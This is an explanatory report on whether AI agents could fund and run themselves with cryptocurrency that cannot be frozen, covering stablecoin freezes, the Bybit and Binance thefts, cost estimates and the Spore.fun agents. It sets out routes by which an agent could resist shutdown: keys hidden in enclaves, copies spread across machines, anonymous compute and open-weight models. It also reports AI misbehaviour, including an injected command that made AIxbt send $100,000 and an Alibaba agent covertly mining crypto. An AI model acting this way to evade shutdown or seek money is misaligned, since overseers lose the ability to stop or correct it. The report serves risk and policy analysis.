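Dai's backing is easier to attack. To keep Dai's price at one dollar, the system has let people swap USDC for Dai at one to one, and Circle can freeze the USDC that the system collects. When the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, USDC made up about half of the backing, and Dai's founder, Rune Christensen, urged the project to prepare to give up the fixed price. Circle is unlikely to freeze this USDC to stop one agent, because that would hurt every Dai holder. But problems at Circle can also lower Dai's price. In March 2023, a bank that held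 part of Circle's reserve failed, USDC briefly fell below 90 cents, and Dai fell with it.

The organisation behind Dai has since renamed itself Sky and promotes a successor, USDS. Holders of Sky's voting token can replace USDS's code, and Sky said around the 2024 launch that those holders might later add a freeze function.

Liquity's LUSD avoids both weaknesses because it accepts only ether as backing and nobody can change its main contracts. But its supply was well under $100 million by 2025, so anyone selling a large amount would push the price down.

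### Bitcoin, ether and privacy coins

After the Binance theft, Ripple could freeze RLUSD, the token it issues, but not XRP, the native asset of the blockchain its founders created. *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026), which relays figures from the tracing company TRM Labs, reports that Ripple froze 40.5 million RLUSD. The thieves had also taken 233 million XRP, worth about $296 million.

The people who run a blockchain can override a native asset's ordinary rules if enough of them agree. In 2016 a thief drained The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. Most of the network's operators adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. A minority refused and continued the old ledger as a separate currency. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive their owners, cites this split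 as the consequence of halting a single contract. Ethereum's operators made no such change after North Korea stole $1.4 billion in ether from the Bybit exchange in 2025, so they probably would not make one over an agent's savings.

Ether is more open to interference on networks built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum, one of these networks, has a Security Council with emergency powers. On the night of the Binance theft, the council took 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens, together worth about $30 million, from the attacker's wallet without the attacker's signature. Base, where most x402 payments take place, also has a security council that helps approve upgrades, so an agent's ether there depends on more people than it would on Ethereum itself.

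Privacy coins such as Monero also have no issuer. Monero hides the sender, recipient and amount of each payment, so an exchange can't check where a customer's coins came from. Many exchanges have dropped privacy coins for this reason. Binance stopped trading Monero in February 2024, and from July 2027 European Union rules will bar exchanges from handling privacy coins.

| Asset | Who can block it | Price in dollars | Ease of selling | Acceptance by sellers |
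|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDT, USDC | The issuer | Steady | Very easy | Wide among crypto businesses; USDC is the usual x402 currency |
| Dai | Nobody at a single address, though Circle can freeze any USDC in the backing | Usually steady | Easy | Limited |
| USDS | Nobody at launch, but Sky's voters could add a freeze | Usually steady | Easy | Limited |
| LUSD | Nobody | Usually close to a dollar | Hard in large amounts | Very rare |
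| Bitcoin, ether | Nobody on their own blockchains, short of a network-wide agreement | Volatile | Very easy | Some shops and online services, often through a payment company |
| Monero | Nobody, short of a network-wide agreement | Volatile | Harder since exchanges dropped it | A few specialised sellers |

A price drop can cost a holder as much as a partial freeze. Ether traded at $2,300 to $2,350 on the day of the Binance theft and at $1,682 in late November. An agent's $1,000 in ether on 29 October would have been worth about $720 a month later. The thieves held more than 420,000 ether soon after the theft. If they kept it all, they lost at least $260 million on paper.

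An agent also can't use ether for an ordinary x402 purchase, because the signed authorisation relies on a function in the token's contract, and ether has no contract. It would have to exchange some ether for USDC first. If it did so only when it needed to pay for something, Circle could freeze no more than the small amount it had just bought. But the agent would have to pay exchange fees and risk a fall in ether's price, which an agent selling one-cent summaries might find hard to afford.

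### A key in a file and a key in an enclave

No issuer can freeze ether or bitcoin, but if an agent's private key is kept in a file, the owner of the machine it runs on may still be able to copy the key. Encrypting the file doesn't prevent this, because the program has to decrypt the key to sign a payment, and the owner can then read it from the machine's memory. A hosting company that receives a warrant may therefore be able to hand the agent's money to the police. The machine's owner can also delete the file, which makes the money permanently inaccessible unless there is another copy of the key.

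The processor encrypts a secure enclave's memory with a secret that stays on the chip. The agent's program generates its private key inside the enclave, so the owner sees only encrypted data. The processor can also sign a statement that identifies the program, which lets outsiders check what code controls the money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* calls such an agent "sovereign" because nobody, including the person who deployed it, can extract the key or sign in its place.

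*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), another speculative paper, cites an experiment called Spore.fun as evidence that agents already hold their own wallets and pay for their own AI models "with no human able to reach in and stop them". An enclave makes it hard to reach in, but the machine's owner can still stop the payments by cutting the power, disconnecting the network or erasing the disk that holds the encrypted key. That would be enough for a government that only wanted the agent to stop spending, but it wouldn't help anyone the agent had robbed, because the stolen money would be stuck in the wallet.

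An agent could share its key among enclaves on several machines, so that each machine's owner could shut down only one copy. If the deployer can update the program and the new version inherits the key, the deployer can write a version that pays out all the money. But if nobody can update the program, nobody can fix a serious bug.

The enclave protects the key but does not improve the agent's decisions. Marino and Juels recount that an attacker injected a command into AIxbt, a popular agent, and made it send $100,000 worth of its ether. If the agent's program requests a payment like that, an enclave will sign it like any other.

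Enclaves also have flaws. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves by attaching inexpensive equipment to a server's memory. The attacks require physical access, so a determined owner, or police who have seized the machine, might get a key that the enclave was supposed to hide.

### Where the money meets a firm

Block producers can delay an agent's signed transfer of ether, as some did with Tornado Cash transactions, but they can rarely prevent it. If the recipient is a company, it can still refuse to deal with the agent. According to Marino and Juels, most of the remaining control is at the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, goods, services or other cryptocurrency.

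Of these businesses, exchanges have the most control, because they hold the keys to the addresses where customers deposit coins. One exchange told ICIJ, correctly, that the technology does not allow it to block deposits, but it can still refuse to credit a suspect deposit to the customer's account or to allow its withdrawal. Tracing software can show whether the coins came from a known theft, and the exchange's identity check should give the police a name.

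These checks miss a lot. ICIJ found that money launderers routinely use the best-known exchanges, and traced hundreds of millions of dollars in suspect cryptocurrency to accounts at Binance. Binance responded that illicit activity on its platform had dropped sharply since 2023, but ICIJ later reported that, according to the tracing company Chainalysis, Binance's figures left out key crime data.

An identity check is a bigger obstacle for an AI agent than for a human criminal, because a program has no identity document of its own. Someone has to open an account for it or lend it one, which gives the authorities a person to question.

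Other cash-out services include private brokers and cryptocurrency ATMs. Many countries require these services to identify their customers, but some services do this much more carefully than others. Tracing is of little use if the broker never checks the results, although it may later help the police find the broker.

Bridges between blockchains usually don't require users to identify themselves. A company that runs a bridge can refuse listed addresses, but it may choose not to. Circle let the money from the Drift theft cross its bridge because it had no court order. Other bridges are run by smart contracts or by groups of independent operators, who often argue that they can't refuse anyone. Investigators can often trace money across a bridge because both blockchains are public, but tracing doesn't stop the transfer.

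Merchants who accept bitcoin often use a payment company that screens the sender's bitcoin address and pays the merchant in dollars. A shop that ships goods also learns the buyer's delivery address. A seller of data or online services may learn nothing about the buyer beyond a payment address and an internet address, so an identity check happens only if the seller asks for one.

### The Bybit theft

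North Korean thefts show how well these controls work against an opponent that every law-abiding firm is trying to block. On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about 500,000 ether, then worth about $1.4 billion, from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within a week. Almost all the money was in ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it.

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, published two progress reports in the following month. ForkLog (2025) reproduces the first, and *Bybit*, an article on the site Digital Money Box, quotes the second.

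| Share of the stolen funds | 4 March 2025 | 20 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 3% | 3.54% |
| Still traceable | 77% | 88.87% |
| "Gone dark" | 20% | 7.59% |
| Converted from ether to bitcoin | 83% | 86.29% |

The thieves had converted 417,348 ether, worth about $1 billion, within eleven days of the theft. That rate, roughly $90 million a day, shows that someone can sell a large amount of ether quickly even while the whole industry is watching, and few agents would ever need to sell that much.

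Zhou expected the weeks after 4 March to be critical for freezing funds, because the coins would start to reach exchanges and brokers. By 20 March, the frozen share had risen by only about half a percentage point, and investigators could still trace 25 times as much money as anyone had frozen. The traceable share had gone up since the first report, presumably because investigators had found some of the money they had lost track of.

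According to Novaknown, more than $1 billion of the Bybit money later became untraceable. In August 2026, nearly eighteen months after the theft, Bybit (2026) announced that it had sued North Korea and the Lazarus Group in an American court and obtained a preliminary injunction freezing stolen assets. An injunction can't stop transfers on the bitcoin network, so the order works only if the money reaches a person or company that will obey it.

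### The Binance theft

The theft from Binance in October 2026 was more than four times as large, and firms stopped far more of it. The hackers took about $6.3 billion from ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes. TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* reports that they broke in through the device of an employee they had invited to a fake job interview.

Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. By half past midnight, about four and a half hours after the theft began, companies and Arbitrum's council had stopped $2.7 billion, or 42 percent of the total. Ripple's freeze was less complete because the thieves had already sold 48 million RLUSD, more than Ripple froze.

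Firms and governments added little to the frozen sum after the first night. The Justice Department still put it at just over $2.7 billion in mid-November. On 23 November, the department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) raised the figure to more than $2.9 billion frozen, seized or returned, about 46 percent of the total. The extra $200 million may partly reflect different ways of counting.

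The difference between 3.5 percent at Bybit and 46 percent at Binance comes mostly from what the hackers stole, which at Binance included billions of dollars in stablecoins along with bitcoin and ether. Quick action by Tether and Circle was also essential, so Novaknown probably goes a little too far in concluding that the response did not explain the difference. But however quickly those companies acted, they could not have frozen the roughly $2.4 billion that the attackers held in bitcoin and ether.

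The FBI then tried to stop the money at the points where it could be converted, publishing the thieves' addresses and asking exchanges and other services to block money from them. Several platforms replied that they are decentralised and cannot stop anyone, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). The tracing company Elliptic counted about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, with money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. It warned that a wallet could pass a check and receive stolen money hours later, so exchanges would have to keep checking instead of relying on a fixed list.

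These obstacles still delayed the thieves. Four weeks after the theft, AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) reported that the launderers were moving closer to cashing out some of the money. They had turned to small services, including one that the FBI had asked not to help them. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said in an interview that further recovery would depend on finding the funds at exchanges in time, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

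### How an AI agent differs from North Korea

Software already automates much of the movement of stolen money. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, described the Binance laundering as "on autopilot", though he thought it was ordinary automation with human oversight, not an AI agent. An agent could probably move its own funds as fast, but it would have more trouble replacing the people involved.

Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that the group behind the theft quickly hands stolen money to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. North Korea has built these relationships over nearly a decade. An agent would have to find such people, persuade them to deal with it and hope they didn't keep the money, since it could do little to punish them.

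North Korea can also leave coins untouched until investigators lose interest. An agent with a server bill due at the end of the month may have to spend its money while people are still looking for it, so a four-week delay that would only inconvenience a government could shut the agent down.

In other respects an agent would have an easier time than the thieves. In response to the thefts, the FBI published addresses, and exchanges around the world searched for the money. An agent with a few hundred dollars from ordinary sales would attract no such effort, and its customers' payments would not come from addresses on anyone's list. The shares frozen after these two thefts are therefore a poor guide to how much of a small agent's money firms would catch, which could well be none.

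North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to fund its weapons programme, so it eventually has to turn much of it into ordinary money or goods. An AI agent may instead want computing power and access to an AI model. If a seller of these accepts ether directly, the agent never has to pass an exchange's identity check, and only the seller's own checks could stop the purchase.

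## Can an AI agent keep itself running on money that cannot be frozen?

An AI agent that can pay for its computing power directly in ether or bitcoin still needs enough money to do so, and someone to keep its machines running. Qu, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) that the technology for such an agent already exists, though they know of no complete example.

Nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the blockchain, and some sellers of AI models and servers already take cryptocurrency. A profit in one narrow field, or in only some months, could be enough to keep an agent running, and running costs are falling. Cloud companies and governments could make such agents rarer, but an agent that one supplier refused could look for another, perhaps in a different country.

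### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as one that obtains and spends the resources it needs to keep running, and plans and acts without continuing human involvement. They describe four levels of independence.

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks while a person pays for everything | Closing the program or cancelling its access |
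| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shutting down the machine or account it depends on |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other machines | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Change its own tools and methods when platforms or markets change | Removing copies faster than it can adapt and replace them |

An agent reaches the second level when it breaks even:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + network fees + retries

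An agent's costs are inference (running the AI model), tools (paid services such as data feeds), hosting (rented servers and storage), network fees for cryptocurrency transfers, and retries after failed attempts. Revenue and costs must cover the same period, such as a week. An agent with savings can keep running through a week of losses, but a lasting shortfall will use up those savings.

A hosting company can still shut down an agent that earns enough to cover its costs. If the agent runs on only one rented server, its balance can't keep it running, because a running program has to sign any transfer. An AI company can also stop the agent by closing the account it uses to access the company's model.

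To survive this, the agent would need copies on several machines. Qu and colleagues expect a group of copies to persist if new ones start faster than hosting companies remove old ones. Every copy has running costs, so money limits how long the agent can keep this up. Ten copies that earn nothing spend its savings ten times as fast as one.

A developer who shares a wallet with the copies can stop them by withdrawing the money. This isn't possible if each copy has sole use of its own key. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer part of the income to appear first, because they give people a reason to build such agents. The authorities could then look for whoever collects the profits.

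### How long would $50,000 last?

Suppose an agent starts with $50,000, the size of Marc Andreessen's grant to Truth Terminal, and never earns anything. Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about one dollar an hour, a figure from the Chinese AI company MiniMax for its M2.5 model writing 100 tokens (short pieces of words) per second. At that price, the money would last 50,000 hours, or about 2,080 days. At 50 tokens per second, MiniMax puts the cost at 30 cents an hour.

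These prices cover only the model. Assuming for this example that hosting adds 10 cents an hour and paid tools add 40 cents, the total is $1.50 an hour and the money lasts 1,389 days. Retries don't raise the total, because the model already runs continuously, but they reduce how much useful work the agent gets for its money.

A stronger model costs much more. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million text tokens read and $50 per million written. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, writes 52.8 tokens per second, so 50 per second is a realistic speed for Fable 5.1. At that speed, it would write 180,000 tokens an hour, which would cost $9. If it read five tokens for every token it wrote, reading would cost another $9 an hour. Anthropic charges less for text the model has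 already processed, so the actual bill could be lower.

| What the agent pays for | Cost per hour | How long $50,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| M2.5 at 50 text tokens per second | $0.30 | 6,944 days |
| M2.5 at 100 per second | $1.00 | 2,083 days |
| M2.5 at 100 per second, hosting and tools | $1.50 | 1,389 days |
| Fable 5.1 at 50 per second, writing only | $9.00 | 231 days |
| Fable 5.1 at 50 per second, reading, hosting and tools | $18.50 | 113 days |

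The agent could make its money last longer by using the model less. If it ran Fable 5.1 for one hour a day but kept its server on all day, it would spend $20.80 a day, and $50,000 would last more than six years. A single gift of that size could therefore keep an agent running for years, even if its income were cut off.

Keeping the money in ether to avoid a freeze makes these estimates less certain. After a fall like the one between the Binance theft and late November 2026, $50,000 in ether would be worth about $36,000. The agent that spends $1.50 an hour could run for about 1,000 days instead of 1,389.

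*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a speculative paper about agents that outlive their owners, argues that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but never dies, because anyone can revive it decades later by sending it money. That is plausible for a smart contract, which stays on the ledger. But an agent that relies on a rented server can be revived only if someone keeps its files after it stops paying, and a hosting company would normally delete them.

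### What agents can earn

Qu and colleagues' main evidence that agents could not yet support themselves was the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, such as 3D animation and architectural design, at least as well as a professional. The best agent they cite succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. That figure is now badly out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November 2026, reports 41.3 percent for the model of that name and between 17.9 and 21.3 percent for the three others it compares.

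However, an agent in this test is given its projects. In a real market it would have to find clients, compete with other bidders, handle complaints and collect payment. It might need a person's identity documents to join a freelance platform, and it would have to pay for the computing used on projects that clients rejected.

Suppose each project pays $100 on success and takes four hours of computing. At $18.50 an hour, an attempt costs $74. With a success rate of 41.3 percent, the agent earns an average of $41.30 per attempt and loses $32.70. To break even, it would need to succeed 74 percent of the time or charge about $179 per project. An agent that spends $1.50 an hour pays $6 per attempt, so it could break even with a success rate of 6 percent. A weaker, cheaper model might therefore be more profitable, if clients kept hiring an agent that usually failed.

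Qu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack good tests that measure revenue and costs together. One of their few examples of real earnings is an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, according to a LinkedIn post. That is about $1.19 an hour, enough to pay for M2.5 at MiniMax's price but not for the hosting and tools as well. One week of earnings reported on social media is weak evidence that the income would last.

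Sales through x402 suggest that an agent would find it hard to break even. An agent that sells one-cent summaries keeps 0.9 cents of each after the facilitator's fee, so it would have to sell 4,000 a day to cover costs of $1.50 an hour. The median seller that Ling and colleagues found in Coinbase's catalogue had earned $3.96 in its lifetime, which would pay for less than three hours of running costs at that rate.

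Even the whole x402 market on Base could support only a limited number of agents. Ling and colleagues' upper bound on independent payments is about $72,000 a day, which would support 2,000 agents with running costs of $1.50 an hour if they received all of it. The lower bound would support fewer than 20. Agents can earn money in other ways, such as trading, but their trading gains often come at the expense of other traders, some of whom also use software.

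*On the Loose*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, treats self-sovereign agents as inevitable but expects competition to hold down their earnings. Agents would bid down the price of online piecework until it paid for little more than "subsistence", and many would turn to crime for higher margins. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent built for a harmless purpose could drift into fraud if fraud paid better. Crime might cover an agent's costs, but it would give investigators a reason to trace its addresses and find its machines.

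### What happened to the Spore.fun agents

Spore.fun tested whether agents could support themselves financially in a real market. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala, a network that sells computing power, launched it on 25 December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed the agents for four months, using their social media posts, Solana's ledger and two interviews with the developers.

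Each agent ran in a secure enclave and had its own wallet and X account. It launched a memecoin through Pump.fun, promoted the coin on X and rented servers from Phala with the money it raised. If the coin's market value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly different settings. If the coin missed that target by a deadline, such as 14 days, the rules required the agent to shut itself down and leave any remaining money to a common fund.

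The agents' income therefore came from people speculating on coins, as Truth Terminal's fortune did, and depended on how long the excitement lasted. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations, but only the original was still running when Hu and Rong wrote their study. On 18 May 2025, its coin had a market value of $1.1 million and its wallet held $114,072.

That balance would cover costs of $1.50 an hour for more than eight years if the agent could sell everything at the stated value. If much of the balance was in its own memecoin, selling it would have pushed down the price. The study reports that the agents funded themselves as designed but does not compare their income with their costs, so it is unclear whether even the survivor earned as much as it spent.

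The agents also relied on people more than the project's slogans suggested. Automated traders bought up new coins as soon as they appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers, so the developers had to change the launch procedure to protect later generations of agents. X could suspend the agents' accounts, which would have taken away their main way of attracting buyers. The developers could also shut down any agent with a kill switch.

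*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) states that even the original developers cannot terminate the Spore.fun agents. The developers may have removed the kill switch after the 2025 study, but *Sovereign Agents* mentions no such change. The 2025 study examined the system in detail and is the better evidence for how it worked at the time. Its findings also count against the claim in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* that no human could stop these agents.

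Little stronger evidence has appeared since. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, lists agents that fund themselves from blockchain revenue among the rarest types. P2P Foundation's *Sovereignty in Machine Intelligence* repeats a project's claim that its agent, Navir, pays for its own servers by selling a token, but includes no supporting financial accounts. Qu and colleagues note that most self-funding agents depend on memecoins alone, so a change in one platform's rules could end their income.

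### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

Marino and Juels argued in July 2025 that giving agents access to cryptocurrency creates new kinds of harm. In their example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. It may be impossible to remove the contract, so it could keep taking victims' money and funding the agent. They call this danger "autonomy". They also warn of "anonymity", meaning that investigators might be unable to connect the contract to the agent, or even to tell that an AI was involved.

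They call their third danger "automaticity". A smart contract can pay a supplier as soon as the supplier meets the agreed conditions, so strangers can do business without trusting each other. An agent could use such contracts to hire criminals or to buy from honest companies. A seller of computing power might not know that its customer was an AI, or that the AI was dangerous.

They support the argument with a case at the Chinese company Alibaba, where researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The case suggests that an agent may look for money without instructions. It does not show that the agent could have kept itself running on that money, because the company could stop it.

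Marino and Juels consider the objection that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes with a new culprit. They reply that agents can operate on a much larger scale than people, make different mistakes and seek money as a means to another goal. The objection still has some merit, because a pyramid scheme is just as hard to remove if a person launched it. The bigger difference is that police can arrest a person but can stop an agent only by shutting down its machines or cutting off what it needs.

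Allen and colleagues call it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. They distinguish an agent's ability to make its own decisions from its ability to resist shutdown, and find that a wallet provides neither. An administrator can still shut down the agent's server. A wallet does provide automation, letting the agent pay without waiting for a person's approval, but ordinary financial companies can offer that too.

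The two papers conflict less than this suggests. Ari Juels is an author of both, and the survey lists unstoppable agents among the dangers for researchers to study. Allen and colleagues are right about an agent on an ordinary server, however much money it has. Marino and Juels are mainly concerned with agents that combine money with machines that are hard to shut down. A wallet doesn't provide those machines, but it lets an agent rent them if someone offers them.

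In their 2026 paper, Hu and Rong describe that combination as a stack of layers, from cables and blockchains up to enclaves and the agent's own program. Each layer can make the agent harder to stop, but a failure at any of them can stop it. They go too far in arguing that the people who run a blockchain cannot refuse particular transactions without breaking its rules, since many of Ethereum's block builders refused Tornado Cash transactions.

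### Computing power for cryptocurrency

The sellers include io.net, Render, Akash and Phala. These networks let owners of computers, from data centres to people at home, rent out spare capacity, and software matches them with buyers. Other companies sell access to AI models, and Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter and AI/ML API as two that accept cryptocurrency. A company that accepts cryptocurrency may still refuse anonymous customers, and if it requires an account, it can close that account. Programs can already buy answers from AI models through x402 without an account, but they usually pay in USDC, which Circle can freeze.

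Access to a strong model may be harder to secure than a server. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) points out that a company that runs a model for its customers can stop an agent at once by banning its account. Buying access through a reseller that takes bitcoin does not remove this control, because the company can also cut off the reseller. An agent can avoid this control by using an open-weight model such as Llama, DeepSeek or Qwen, whose files anyone can download and run. But it could not then use Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the 41.3 percent success rate on freelance projects, because Anthropic does not release the files.

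The networks could probably supply one agent with the computing it needs. Allen and colleagues expect the networks to be cheaper than ordinary cloud companies for small jobs, such as running an existing model, but want better cost comparisons. Slow and unreliable connections between the machines hamper very large jobs, such as training a leading model. The networks' total capacity is harder to judge, because a count of registered processors can include machines that are busy, offline or too weak for a large model. Thousands of copies of the agent would need a much larger number of suitable machines, and would have to outbid other customers for them.

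Authorities can act against the sellers more easily than against the agent. A court can order a hosting company to shut down a server, and police can seize a machine in someone's home. If buyers and sellers are matched by a smart contract that nobody can change, a court order against the contract has no effect, but each machine still has an owner in some country who can switch it off, whether or not it has an enclave.

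Investigators first have to find the machine running the agent, and its owner may live in a country that won't help them. The owner may also not know that the customer is an agent the authorities want to stop. Sanctions give American sellers a reason to screen payments, but screening won't catch an agent that nobody has sanctioned.

Unlike exchanges, sellers of computing power generally don't have to identify their customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. The essay in Hyperdimensional suggests that nobody should be able to rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. A rule limited to large customers would make it harder for an agent to run thousands of copies of itself, but it probably wouldn't cover a single agent spending $1.50 an hour.
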